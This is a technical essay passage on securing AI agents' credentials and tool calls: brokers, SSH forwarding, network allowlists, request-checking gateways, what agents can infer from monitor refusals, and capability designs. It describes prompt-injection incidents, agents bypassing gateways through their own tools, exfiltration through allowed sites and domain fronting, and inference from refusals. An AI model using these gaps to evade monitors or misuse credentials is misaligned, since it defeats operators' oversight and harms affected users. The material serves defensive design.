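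However, a broker doesn't reduce what the key can do. The agent can perform any action that the accounting service accepts under the key, as long as the broker forwards the request. If the broker checks only the destination, it forwards every request to the accounting service, so the agent can do everything the key allows there. If the key can read, change and delete invoices, so can the agent. Maiti makes a similar point about attackers, who would gain access to the proxy's interface but not to the keys.

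An operator can reduce A by getting the service to issue a key with fewer rights, or reduce F by having the broker check more than the destination, but hiding the key reduces neither.

### SSH agent forwarding

SSH is a standard way to log in to remote machines. Programmers also use it with Git, which tracks changes to code. The user has a private key, and the server has the matching public key. To log in, the user's software signs data that identifies the connection, using the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key, so the private key never leaves the user's side.

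Many people use an "SSH agent" to do the signing. This small program, whose name is older than AI agents, holds private keys and signs what other programs send it. Forwarding makes it available from another machine or, in this case, from inside a sandbox. Docker forwards the user's SSH agent into its sandboxes by default, although sandbox packages in its newest format must request forwarding. Programs in the sandbox can get signatures but can't read or copy the private keys.

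This is use without possession, but it still gives the sandboxed program a lot of authority. A server admits anyone who provides a valid signature, so a program that can get signatures can log in to any server that accepts the user's keys, as long as the network rules let it connect. It can't take the key and log in later from another machine. Collecting signatures in advance wouldn't help either, because each login signature is valid for only one connection.

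Programmers sign commits, which are recorded sets of changes, to show who stands behind them, and Docker recommends forwarding for this as well. A commit signed from inside the sandbox still has a valid signature after the session ends. For a user who wants to sign only changes they have read, the forwarded program is an oracle because, like the company signing service, it doesn't check for a review.

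### Secrets in the reply

Docker filters replies because a service might repeat the key, for instance in an error message that quotes the request's headers. The filter detects the key in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that filtering "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden". For example, a service might split the key between two fields. The filter also doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way communication. If a reply is only part of a file, or is compressed in a way the filter doesn't support, the proxy returns an error instead of forwarding the reply.

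A filter that looks for known strings can't catch every key in a reply, because a service can transform a key in any number of ways. Operators usually can't change what a service puts in its replies, but they can choose which services receive the key, so the list of approved hosts protects the key better than the filter does.

A reply can also contain a credential that the broker has never handled. Many services accept a long-lived secret and return a session token, which the program temporarily uses instead. Anthropic's broker changes only outgoing requests, so the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form and the agent then possesses a working credential. Deleting the original secret from the vault doesn't remove the token from the sandbox, and the token may keep working until it expires or the service cancels it. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and put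 the resulting token in the vault. When a user signs in through OAuth, Docker's proxy normally keeps the real token and gives the sandbox a substitute, but the author of a sandbox package can turn this off, and the sandbox then receives the real token.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a design for a stricter broker, defines secrets to include session tokens that the agent could reuse. It aims to keep the agent from ever getting the secret "or any functional equivalent". Checking whether the agent got either one is a better test than checking whether the original string stayed outside the sandbox.

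### What a list of addresses restricts

A network sandbox mostly allows or blocks traffic based on its destination. Docker's *Local policy* has users choose one of three starting points. "Open" allows all traffic. "Locked Down" blocks all traffic, including traffic to the company that runs the model, until the user adds exceptions. "Balanced" blocks traffic by default but allows AI providers, code hosts, package managers and common cloud services. In an earlier version, Docker's *Network policies* gave new sandboxes access to the whole internet except private and local addresses, so the newer "Balanced" setting is considerably stricter.

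Lists like these can stop a simple theft. If a web page tricks an agent into sending customer records to an address that isn't on the list, the proxy blocks the request. But a rule that checks only the destination can't allow one request to a host and forbid another. Requests to read an invoice and to delete it go to the same host, and requests to download private code and to publish it may do so too.

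The problem is greatest on sites where anyone can have an account. Docker warns that allowing `github.com` gives access to everything there, including material that users upload, and that agents could use such sites to send data out. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* contains much the same warning. The same page says that an agent manipulated by injected text can't send data to servers the attacker controls. At best, this is true of the attacker's own machines, because an attacker may be able to receive the data through an account on an allowed site. Allowlist entries that cover many services are also risky. Docker points out that its default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI, and advises users to remove entries they don't need.

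Restricting hostnames doesn't always determine where a request ends up. The proxy built into Anthropic's sandbox relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might use domain fronting, in which a connection names one host but the request inside it is for another. For a stronger guarantee, it recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic. Vercel says its sandboxes have a similar limit, because a list of domains controls which hostname a connection negotiates but not which site behind that hostname receives the request.

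The list also covers only traffic that passes through the proxy. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict it. Docker runs some tool servers on the user's own computer, outside the sandbox and with that computer's permissions, and tells users to treat them as trusted.

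Services on the same computer raise the same issue. Programs often communicate through local sockets, and Anthropic's sandbox lets users give sandboxed commands access to particular ones. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the Docker socket would effectively give those commands access to the whole host system. The sandbox would still block direct access, but the commands could go through Docker instead.

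Anthropic says that any form of network isolation that allows outgoing traffic can still leak data the agent can read. Shortening the list of allowed hosts helps, but few agents can work with an empty list. Maiti's research agents are allowed to reach only three hosts, including a code host and a project tracker, which are both designed to store what people send them. An operator who can't shorten the list any further can still reduce what the agent can read.

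### Brokers that check the request

A broker that can read a request can check more than the request's address. When Anthropic's coding agent on the web sends code to GitHub, a proxy checks that the code is going to the branch the user configured, and only then attaches the token (Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*). Even if the token is valid for other branches, the agent can't use it to change them through this proxy.

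Four designs from 2026 go further in this direction. CapSeal restricts the form of each request. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) also checks which person the agent is acting for. Maiti's healthcare company planned to run a broker in a separate container, called a sidecar, next to each agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes replacing reusable keys with signatures that a person has authorised in advance.

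| Design | What it checks before using a credential | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CapSeal | Method, host, path and structure of web requests; server, command and arguments for SSH; number of calls | Tests of a prototype |
| aiAuthZ | User's identity and role, tool, arguments, number of calls | Tests of the authorisation checks |
| Healthcare sidecar | Destination, size, number of calls | No measurements of the sidecar |
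| Agent Authenticator | Service, action, expiry date and, for risky actions, a person's approval | Design only |

In CapSeal, the agent first asks the broker for permission to perform one type of action, such as posting data with a certain structure to one path on one host. If the policy allows it, the broker issues a handle, in effect a capability, that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. Each call includes a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so nobody can replay a recorded call.

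Jin and colleagues rejected SSH agent forwarding because they thought it was too hard to limit what a caller does with the signatures. Instead, their broker logs in to the server itself. It confirms the server's identity, runs a command that fits an approved template and returns a limited amount of output. This gives the operator much more control, but people who rely on ordinary SSH forwarding would have to change how they work.

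The tests used prompts designed to make an agent reveal a web service's key. The key leaked in every trial with the two systems that gave it to the agent, but never with CapSeal. This is strong evidence that the broker kept the key out of the agent's reach, though the lack of leaks is to be expected when the agent doesn't have the key.

The tests provide much less evidence about misuse. Jin and colleagues also tried to get the agent to use its credentials on the wrong host or path, or to run forbidden SSH commands. None of these attempts succeeded with CapSeal or the other two systems, so the tests don't show that CapSeal's extra checks made a difference, though harder attempts might. The checks added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

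The operator can also infer little about a request's purpose from its structure. A payment to a thief can have the same fields as a payment to a supplier. To tell them apart, the operator would have to restrict the values in those fields as well.

**aiAuthZ.** Kodathala's gateway authorises each tool call and also checks who is asking. Each user signs their messages with a secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message in the session. A stranger's text that claims to come from the owner lacks the owner's signature. The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool and whether the arguments comply with rules on file paths, web addresses and recipients. It replaces the name of a secret with its value only after the call passes.

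Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios in which someone other than the owner tries to get an agent to do something harmful. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. The gateway blocked every harmful call the models attempted. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy forbidding a tool will obviously block it, but thinks the result is valuable because the outcome was the same for every model.

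A test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, was less favourable. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, but the two models resisted every attack even without it, so it had no successful attacks to prevent. Its policy allowed payments only to known payees, so it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one, which reduced success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. The identity check didn't contribute, because the injected text reached an agent that was already working for the authorised user. Kodathala points out that any gateway with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

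Kodathala also found that agents could bypass the gateway without any special effort. In tests with two agent systems that still had their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. This is a strong argument for brokers, because a tool that bypasses the gateway can't use a key that only the gateway holds, although it can still do anything that doesn't require a key.

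Maiti's healthcare sidecar accepts requests from the agent's container, adds the key and forwards them. It limits their number, size and destinations, but Maiti doesn't describe any checks on what the agent requests. Maiti writes in the abstract that the company deployed the whole architecture, but later calls it the "current migration target". The newest machines Maiti describes as in use, from March 2026, still kept credentials in files. The audit is therefore good evidence of the problem the sidecar is meant to solve, but not of how well the sidecar works.

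**Agent Authenticator.** Ganesan starts from the passkey, which replaces passwords with a separate key for each website. A device holds the keys, and the browser decides which site a key is for. Ganesan proposes a version for agents in which secure hardware holds a separate key for each service. The software that runs the agent identifies the service from the actual connection, so a misled model can't get a signature for the wrong one. A person signs a mandate that specifies which services the agent may use, what it may do there and until when. For each risky action, the person receives a summary on their own device and approves only that action.

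This would address a weakness of SSH agent forwarding, because the signing program would check each request against the mandate before signing. But Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements. The hardware would prevent anyone from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. Ganesan also worries that people who get too many requests will approve them without reading them. Even if everything worked, an agent misled by injected text could still misuse the services its mandate allows.

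### Theft and misuse

People who see brokers as a major advance tend to be concerned about stolen keys. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. In another, a worm stole the tokens that developers use to publish packages, then used them to add itself to packages the victims maintained. Attacks like these depend on finding usable keys on the machine, and a sandbox that contains only placeholders has none.

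In another incident from Ganesan's collection, an agent read malicious instructions planted in a public GitHub project, then copied material from private projects into a public one. The agent had a single token that worked for every project its user could reach. Hiding the token would not have prevented this, since the agent needed only to use it. A broker that checked only the host would have forwarded both the requests to read the private material and the one to publish it. Ganesan expects a mandate that named the permitted projects to contain the damage, but nobody has tested that design.

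Ganesan takes these accounts from security companies, not from the operators of the affected systems. Maiti's audit does come from an operator, but it reports exposed keys rather than a case in which an agent got a forbidden result through a broker.

A broker can limit misuse even when it doesn't prevent it. Suppose an attacker controls the invoice agent for ten minutes and the broker forwards at most 60 requests a minute. The attacker can make at most 600 requests, all to approved services, and the operator has a log of each one. An attacker who stole the key would face none of these limits. The limits make a big difference if the service only reads invoices, but if it makes payments, the first request may be enough to do the damage.

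Critics can therefore say that a broker moves the problem, because the operator no longer has to worry much about who has a copy of the key but has to decide which requests the broker should honour. Kodathala also acknowledges that permitted calls can together produce an unwanted result, as they did with the Visa module.

Using a broker is still safer than giving an agent the key, even though the critics are right about misuse. An agent that has the key can do everything it could do through the broker, and it can also leak the key. A broker also lets the operator add stricter rules later. In the meantime, the simplest improvement is often to ask the service for a key with fewer permissions. A key that can only read invoices can't be used to delete them, whether the request comes through the broker, through a tool the operator forgot about or from someone who stole the key.

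## What an agent learns from a monitor's refusals

An agent learns from a monitor's refusal when the decision to block a call depends on something the agent doesn't know, such as a customer's records or an undisclosed spending limit. If the agent could have worked out beforehand that the monitor would block the call, it learns nothing new from the refusal. Researchers who study statistical databases analyzed this problem about twenty years ago.

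### Refusals in statistical databases

Saltzer and Schroeder's salary file, which gives out averages but no individual salaries, is a statistical database. A program called an auditor protects the individual salaries by refusing any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one. The obvious way for the auditor to decide is to look at the true answer and refuse only if giving it would reveal a salary.

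*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from Kobbi Nissim in which this goes wrong. A database holds three real numbers, and nobody may learn any of them. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

Suppose the largest were 9. The user wouldn't know which of the numbers it was, or how the other two divided the remaining 6, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse. The same is true of any largest number above 5. The largest can't be below 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. So the largest must be 5, which means all three numbers are 5. The user now knows the whole database, even though the auditor refused to answer the second query.

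A refusal may also reveal protected information when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and nobody is allowed to learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second can't be close to 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50. An auditor that keeps a record of only the questions it answered will miss this, because the sum of 50 is harmless by itself.

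In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing, which is also the subject of their journal article *Denials leak information* (2013). An auditor is simulatable if somebody without access to the data could reproduce its decisions from the past questions, the past answers and the new question. Let h be the history of questions and answers, q the new question, and D the decision. For any two databases x and x′ that fit the history,

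D(h, q, x) = D(h, q, x′).

The user can compute a simulatable auditor's decision before asking, so a refusal can't rule out any data the user still thought possible. After giving the sum of three numbers as 15, such an auditor refuses to name the largest, whatever the numbers are, because the answer might be 5, which would reveal that all three are 5.

An auditor that refuses whenever some possible answer would reveal a secret also refuses when the largest value is 9 and the answer would have been safe. If every secret is either 0 or 1, it has to refuse every sum, because any sum might turn out to be the highest possible, which would show that every secret in it is 1. Shmatikov notes that such cases suggest checking the actual values, but checking them is what makes refusals informative.

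Later work tried to reduce this drawback or strengthen the protection. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics whose refusals don't leak information about the data. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* aims for "full deniability", under which a user learns nothing about the sensitive data. A database can also add random noise to its answers, but a gateway can't do the same with a payment, which has to be exact.

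### Which refusals are predictable?

The same test applies to an agent's monitor. An agent learns nothing from a refusal it could have predicted from the rules it has, its earlier calls and the replies to them.

| The decision depends on | Example | What a refusal tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A rule the agent has | Its instructions list the permitted tools | Nothing new |
| A hidden threshold | Only the operator knows the largest permitted refund | The limit is below the amount requested |
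| Hidden data | An order must belong to the customer | The order isn't this customer's |
| Other callers' activity | Several agents share a daily limit | Other agents have been using the service |

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gate for tool calls, keeps the operator's policy out of the model's input, so its money ceilings are hidden thresholds. An operator can keep refusals from disclosing a ceiling by telling the agent what it is. This gives away little, since refusals would gradually reveal it anyway. The disclosure in the last row is harder to avoid. A cap on questions about a secret has to count all callers together, so a caller who reaches it early learns that somebody else has been asking.

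Monitors often combine several kinds of rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the records behind the tools before each call. Its rules require, for example, that an order belong to the logged-in customer and that the customer have confirmed the exact change. In simulated customer-service work, it stopped 1,702 calls, including 551 that didn't fit the agent's tool interface and 338 that would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. An agent could have predicted both kinds of refusal from its tool descriptions, instructions and conversation. Another 268 calls concerned something the customer didn't own, which the agent may not have known.

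The monitor in *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer five fixed questions about each proposed call, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments. A fixed list of rules then turns the answers into a verdict. The model bases its answers on the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and the results of earlier calls, all of which the agent has normally seen too. The agent can therefore learn from refusals how the monitor judges calls, but nothing about records it hasn't seen.

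### Tracing what follows a refusal

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) aims to limit the damage after a refusal has disclosed something. An agent under an attacker's influence may infer a fact from a refusal and pass it on in a later, permitted call. Systems that track where data came from tend to miss this because the refused call returned no data to track.

Chinaei's monitor, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of the session, with nodes for tool calls, the data they return and the separate fields within that data. Arrows show which call produced which data and which later calls used it. When ARM refuses a call, it adds a node for that call, with its arguments and the reason for the refusal. It also draws an arrow from this node to the next call, to show that the refusal may have influenced it. Chinaei calls this arrow "counterfactual" because the agent might have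 acted differently without the refusal. If a chain of arrows leading to a proposed call includes a counterfactual one, ARM refuses that call too.

ARM can't observe the model's reasoning, so it assumes that a refusal influenced the next call. Chinaei acknowledges that this will block some harmless calls and miss influence that appears only several steps later. The overblocking could be severe because the published algorithm, taken literally, makes no exception for a corrected version of the refused call. ARM would refuse the correction, record that refusal, and then refuse the call after it. The paper's stated goals concern sensitive actions such as sending email, so a practical version would presumably apply the rule only to those.

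Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios, running each with the graph and with a simpler record used only to check whether a value had appeared earlier in the session. ARM blocked the forbidden action in all three with the graph and in none with the simpler record, and each evaluation took less than a millisecond. Only one scenario involved a refusal. The other two tested untrusted data that had passed through an intermediate tool, and a record with both trusted and untrusted fields. Chinaei designed each scenario so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, so the results show that those features work, but not how often they would help.

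The scenario about refusals also doesn't show a disclosure. In it, ARM refuses to read a protected file because the file's path matches a fixed pattern. ARM doesn't check whether the file exists, so it would refuse either way, and the agent can't learn from the refusal that the file is there. This refusal is safe by the standard of simulatable auditing. It would be unsafe if it came from the file system, with different messages for missing and protected files.

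Chinaei's formal guarantee for ARM is that no sensitive call influenced by untrusted data goes ahead without at least one check, provided the operator routes every call through ARM. Chinaei doesn't claim that ARM catches all leakage through refusals, or leakage through timing or the model's unseen reasoning. The paper reports no false-alarm rate and no large-scale tests with leading models, and it leaves out groups of agents and malicious users. Leaving out malicious users matters for the agent that answers suppliers' questions about invoices, because its replies don't pass through a tool and could reveal facts a supplier shouldn't learn.

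### What a reason is worth

An agent that knows why a monitor refused its call can often fix the call. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), gives detailed reasons for its refusals. For example, when it blocks an email, it explains that sending it would release sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and advises against writing to external addresses. This feedback is meant to get the agent to stop or try something else instead of repeating the call.

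Sankar and colleagues measured the benefit of giving reasons for refusals with five models from the Qwen family. In one set of runs, agents learned only that a call had been blocked. In the other, they also received the failed rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With reasons, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. The share of tasks completed rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Four models did better with reasons. The largest did worse, but it had received no refusals in most of the tasks behind its decline.

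Ma and colleagues compared three responses in 70 benchmark cases where an attacker used text to try to redirect the agent and the monitor had refused at least one call.

| Response to a refused call | Tasks completed | Repeated refusals, among cases with a refusal | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 60% | 56% | 0% |
| Fixed message, "Tool call denied" | 53% | 70% | 0% |
| No message | 50% | 77% | 3% |

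Giving reasons beat the fixed message by five tasks out of 70, which is weak evidence by itself, but reasons also did better in the larger experiment. Saying nothing did worst on all three measures. It probably doesn't hide much either, because an agent can notice that a result is missing.

Neither experiment measured what the reasons disclosed. Mellafe Zuvic's trial, which also returned reasons, tested only whether the gate would hold. The experimental evidence all comes from prototypes on benchmark tasks or prepared tests, and the case for simulatable auditing is mathematical. Ma and colleagues name OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as deployed products that check tool calls, but they didn't test how either handles refusals. These works therefore provide little evidence of how much agents in everyday use learn from refusals, or how much they would lose if monitors explained less.

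People who maintain agents also need to know why a monitor refused a call. Sankar and colleagues' monitor refuses a call if the call breaks a rule or if the data needed to check the rule is missing or malformed. A developer who sees only "denied" can't tell whether the agent misbehaved or a database connection broke.

### Choosing what to say

An operator can decide separately for each rule whether a refusal should name it. If the agent could have predicted the refusal, naming the rule discloses nothing and may prevent several failed calls. Explaining refusals conflicts with protecting hidden information only when the rule depends on hidden data or thresholds.

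For those rules, the most helpful responses can also reveal the most. Sankar and colleagues built a tool that searches for a similar call the policy would allow. In their example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the agent tries to spend 70, and the tool proposes 40. The agent could infer from a bare refusal only that fewer than 70 units remained, but it can infer from the proposal that at least 40 remain. In tests on recorded refusals, the tool found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of an argument's value. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method, which the agent may well be entitled to know. Sankar and colleagues haven't yet given the proposals to working agents.

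A fixed refusal message leaves out the details but still reveals the decision. ScopeGate distinguishes five reasons for refusal. Counting approval as a sixth possible reply, each reply carries at most about 2.6 bits by the counting limit from the PIN attacks, compared with one bit for a plain yes or no. But in Shmatikov's first example, the auditor gave no reason and still revealed three numbers. To protect hidden data, the operator may have to change what the decision depends on as well as shorten the message.

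If the invoice gateway replies "not found" for an invoice that doesn't exist and "not permitted" for one that belongs to another supplier, the agent can tell which invoice numbers are real. The gateway could instead search only the logged-in supplier's invoices and reply "no such invoice on this account" in both cases. The reply then depends only on invoices the supplier is entitled to see, and the agent still gets an explanation it can pass on.

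A gateway could give the reasons for a refusal only to a person and send the agent a fixed message. ARM's audit log could serve this purpose. It records each call's arguments, the decision, the reason and the result of every check, and it links the entries so that later changes are detectable. Developers can then use the log to debug refusals. The agent, however, may keep repeating a call it could have corrected, or wait for somebody to read the log. Anyone who then tells the agent what went wrong may also disclose what the fixed message was hiding. None of the experiments tested this arrangement, so the delay and staff time it would require are unknown.

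Ending the session after a certain number of refusals limits how many the agent can learn from. ARM similarly blocks any tool after 100 calls in a session, but it counts permitted calls as well. Like a cap on PIN checks, a limit on refusals works only if each refusal discloses little and the count doesn't restart with each session.

Such a limit would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Even when Ma and colleagues' monitor gave full reasons, 56% of the agents that were refused once were refused again. Half of all refused agents still completed the user's task, so at least some of those refused more than once must have succeeded. An operator who stopped every agent at its second refusal would have lost that work. Counting only refusals that depend on hidden information would interrupt fewer agents, since mistakes about public rules would no longer count toward the limit.

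## Capability-based designs: what they cure and what they leave

Hardy's solution was to have customers give the compiler capabilities instead of file names. Several recent designs for agents use the same idea. It prevents the classic confused deputy problem, but a caller whose capabilities are all valid can still use a service as an oracle.

### References that carry authority

The term "capability" comes from a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. In *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) gives the classical definition of a capability as an object's name paired with a set of access rights. An ordinary file name has no rights attached and anyone can type one, so the operating system must check separately whether the program that sent it may open the file.

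A capability therefore has to be unforgeable, meaning that a program can't make one for an object it has no access to. Habitat Chronicles' introductory essay *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) contrasts C++, where a program can turn any number into a pointer and so reach any memory address, with Java, where a program can't make up a reference to an object.

KeyKOS, from Hardy's company Key Logic, was an entire operating system built on capabilities. It ran on IBM mainframes in the 1980s. Some of its programs ran for years, a few of them even while their owners replaced the computer. Hardy found that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, though he had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage. The systems were smaller because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms for naming and checking. KeyKOS strongly influenced seL4, a later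 operating system with a formal proof that its code is correct.

The object-capability model describes most such systems. It treats every resource as an object and every reference to an object as a capability. A program can get a reference by creating the object, by receiving the reference from its own creator at the start, or by receiving it later from another program. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already have references to both of them. A transfer therefore can't link two programs that had no chain of references between them, and an operator can confine a group of programs by ensuring that no reference leads out of it.

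A capability-based design can stop leaks only if it keeps capabilities separate from data. In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that capability systems can't stop secrets from leaking. In the example, a program with low clearance stores its capability for writing to a low-security file inside that file. A program with high clearance reads the capability out and uses it to copy secrets into the file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reply that the attack works only in systems where capabilities can go wherever data can, and that KeyKOS and nearly all other capability systems don't allow this. Their reply is less reassuring for AI agents, because if a capability is a string that the language model can see, the model may copy it into an email like any other text.

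### Narrowing and revoking

Suppose Alice has full access to a file and wants Bob only to read it. She creates an object that forwards read requests and has no operation for writing, then gives Bob a reference to that object. Capability designers call this attenuation. It also works with services that weren't designed for capabilities, so a gateway can wrap a key that gives access to every invoice in an object that can read only one.

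Revoking access takes a similar arrangement, because Alice can't reach into Bob's memory and remove a reference. She creates two linked objects, F and R, gives F to Bob and keeps R. Requests to F go through R to the file. To end Bob's access, Alice makes R drop its reference to the file. Bob still has F, but it no longer reaches the file. If he has passed F to Ted, Ted loses access too. David Redell described this method in 1974, yet researchers kept claiming for decades that capability systems couldn't revoke access. That claim was one of the mistaken "proofs" that Miller and Shapiro complained about.

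### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

The table compares Tymshare's system with the one Hardy proposed.

| Step | With file names | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Staff install the compiler | They license it to write anywhere in SYSX | They give it a capability for the statistics file |
| A customer requests debugging output | The customer types any file name | The customer passes a capability for a file |
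| The compiler writes the output | It asks the operating system to open the named file | It writes through the capability it received |
| The operating system checks the request | It finds the licence and allows the write | It has no name to look up |

The second step makes the misuse impossible to express. A customer can still type "(SYSX)BILL", but the compiler doesn't turn text into file access. To direct the output to the billing file, the customer would have to pass a capability for it. Anyone with that capability could overwrite the file without the compiler's help.

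Hardy left readers the exercise of showing that access lists don't solve the problem. One answer starts by replacing the compiler's broad licence with a list that lets it write only to the statistics file. This protects the billing file, but a customer can still give (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics. Capabilities prevent this attack too, because the customer has no capability for the statistics file.

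A careless programmer could still make the compiler send debugging output through its own capability for the statistics file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs. But with capabilities, a customer can no longer cause this mistake by choosing a file name.

### Do capabilities solve the oracle problem?

Someone impressed by this result might argue as follows:

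1. A gateway does harm by using authority that the caller didn't supply.
2. A capability joins naming and authorisation, so a caller who names an object also supplies the authority to use it.
3. The gateway therefore can't exceed the caller's authority.

The claim that harm comes from authority the caller didn't supply is true of the compiler but not of many other oracles. The bank programmer who worked out PINs from about 15 replies was allowed to use the verification command. A capability limited to that command and one account would have authorised every call. Likewise, a capability for summaries of a contract authorises the summary that reveals the price. An operator could issue a capability that expires after three calls, which would protect a PIN well. But the operator would have to choose that limit by analysing what each answer discloses, and capability theory doesn't provide that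 analysis.

Whether a capability joins a resource's name to the authority to use it depends on the kind of capability. Miller, Yee and Shapiro contrast object references with a model in which capabilities are like keys. The holder of a key ring chooses the key and the door separately, and a deputy that tries every key until one works can become confused again. A gateway has the same problem if it accepts a token that authorises "paying suppliers" and takes the payee's name as a separate argument.

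Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, tested the conclusion formally. They consider an object that an attacker wants to change. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for each such object, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The object's final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written that final value directly.

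A simplified version of the compiler meets this test under capabilities, because a customer can't obtain a reference to a protected file. But a deputy that already has a reference to a protected object can fail it, because an attacker can change the object through the deputy without naming it. The deputy may copy a value chosen by the attacker into the object, as when a web server passes hostile text to a database. Or it may write 41 or 42 depending on a yes or no that the attacker controls.

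Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if the deputy starts without a reference to any protected object the attacker wants to change and can't look one up. They add that this restriction makes their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. A gateway breaks the restriction by design, because it holds a key that the agent doesn't have.

The argument's conclusion would offer no protection if a defender used "authority" in Miller and Shapiro's broad sense, where it covers everything a caller can bring about through others. The agent's authority would then include whatever the gateway does at its request, so the gateway could never exceed that authority, even by paying anyone the agent named.

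As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues propose tracking where values come from. The system labels each value according to the least trusted party that has influenced it, and refuses to write the value to any object that party couldn't write to directly. A simpler version follows only values that a program reads and copies, so it misses influence over which value the program chooses, such as 41 or 42. The full version tracks that influence too. In their model, it prevents every confused-deputy attack without restricting how people write programs, though it takes more computation. Designers can exempt steps where they intend outside influence, such as calculating a bill from the size of the customer's program.

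### The case for access lists

Most operating systems use access lists, which record who may use each object. In a table with users down the side and objects along the top, an access list is a column and one user's capabilities are a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject the common conclusion that the two are equivalent, because an access list points from the object to its users, so programs need a separate way to name the object. In practice, access lists also give rights to whole user accounts, while capability systems can give each running program its own rights.

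Tyler Close makes the related argument in *ACLs don't* that an access list can't reliably decide whether to allow a request involving more than two parties, because information about who asked for what gets lost along the way. Close blames this loss for cross-site request forgery and for clickjacking, in which a web page tricks a visitor into pressing a hidden button that belongs to another site.

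The dispute mattered in practice when a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) working group was deciding how web pages should send requests to other sites. Under the leading proposal, CORS, browsers could attach the user's cookies to these requests. Close, who supported a rival proposal without cookies, said that CORS introduced confused-deputy weaknesses. Hickson (2010) replied that problems arise only when developers misuse CORS, for instance by accepting identifiers from other sites without validating them, and that avoiding this was "just a matter of good design". Close thought such validation was impossible in many common cases, a claim Hickson called nonsense.

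In November 2009, Stachowiak (2009) of Apple suggested that a site should either never send requests to one site on behalf of another or make sure that such requests always look different from its own. Close (2010) expected developers to find this rule burdensome and easy to get wrong. In December 2009, Stachowiak (2009) asked whether the formal advantages of capabilities mattered enough in practice, given that websites already depended on cookies and nobody had a workable replacement for keeping users logged in.

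Hill (2011), who co-chaired the group that took over CORS, saw the dispute as philosophical. Attackers could already send harmful requests across sites, and Hill didn't think CORS gave them a new kind of attack. The W3C eventually dropped the rival proposal, according to a notice on its *Uniform Messaging Policy* (2014). In *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found misconfigured checks on real websites, which gives some support to Close's prediction that developers would get them wrong.

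Jerry Leichter raised a different objection to *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), which Frantz (2015) quotes in a mailing-list post. Leichter thought the paper improved the capability model to answer its critics but judged access lists in their simplest form. VMS, an older operating system, combined an object's list with others for the process, the group and the whole system. *Access Control in a World of Software Diversity* (Abadi, Birrell and Wobber) similarly proposes access lists that take into account which programs have run as well as who the user is. Frantz answered that several systems already used the object-capability model in the 1970s, so it wasn't a late improvement.

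Defenders of access lists are right that careful checks on each request can work for a gateway, as they did for Quarkslab's medical assistant. Quarkslab's shorter repair removed the patient number from the tool's arguments. This has much the same effect as a capability, because the model can't specify another patient. Where an operator can use it, this repair is safer, because nobody has to remember to check the removed argument. But if the agent has to choose among hundreds of suppliers, somebody still has to decide which ones it may pay.

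### CaMeL: tags on data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it, rather than references to objects. This makes CaMeL closer to Rajani and colleagues' provenance tracking than to KeyKOS.

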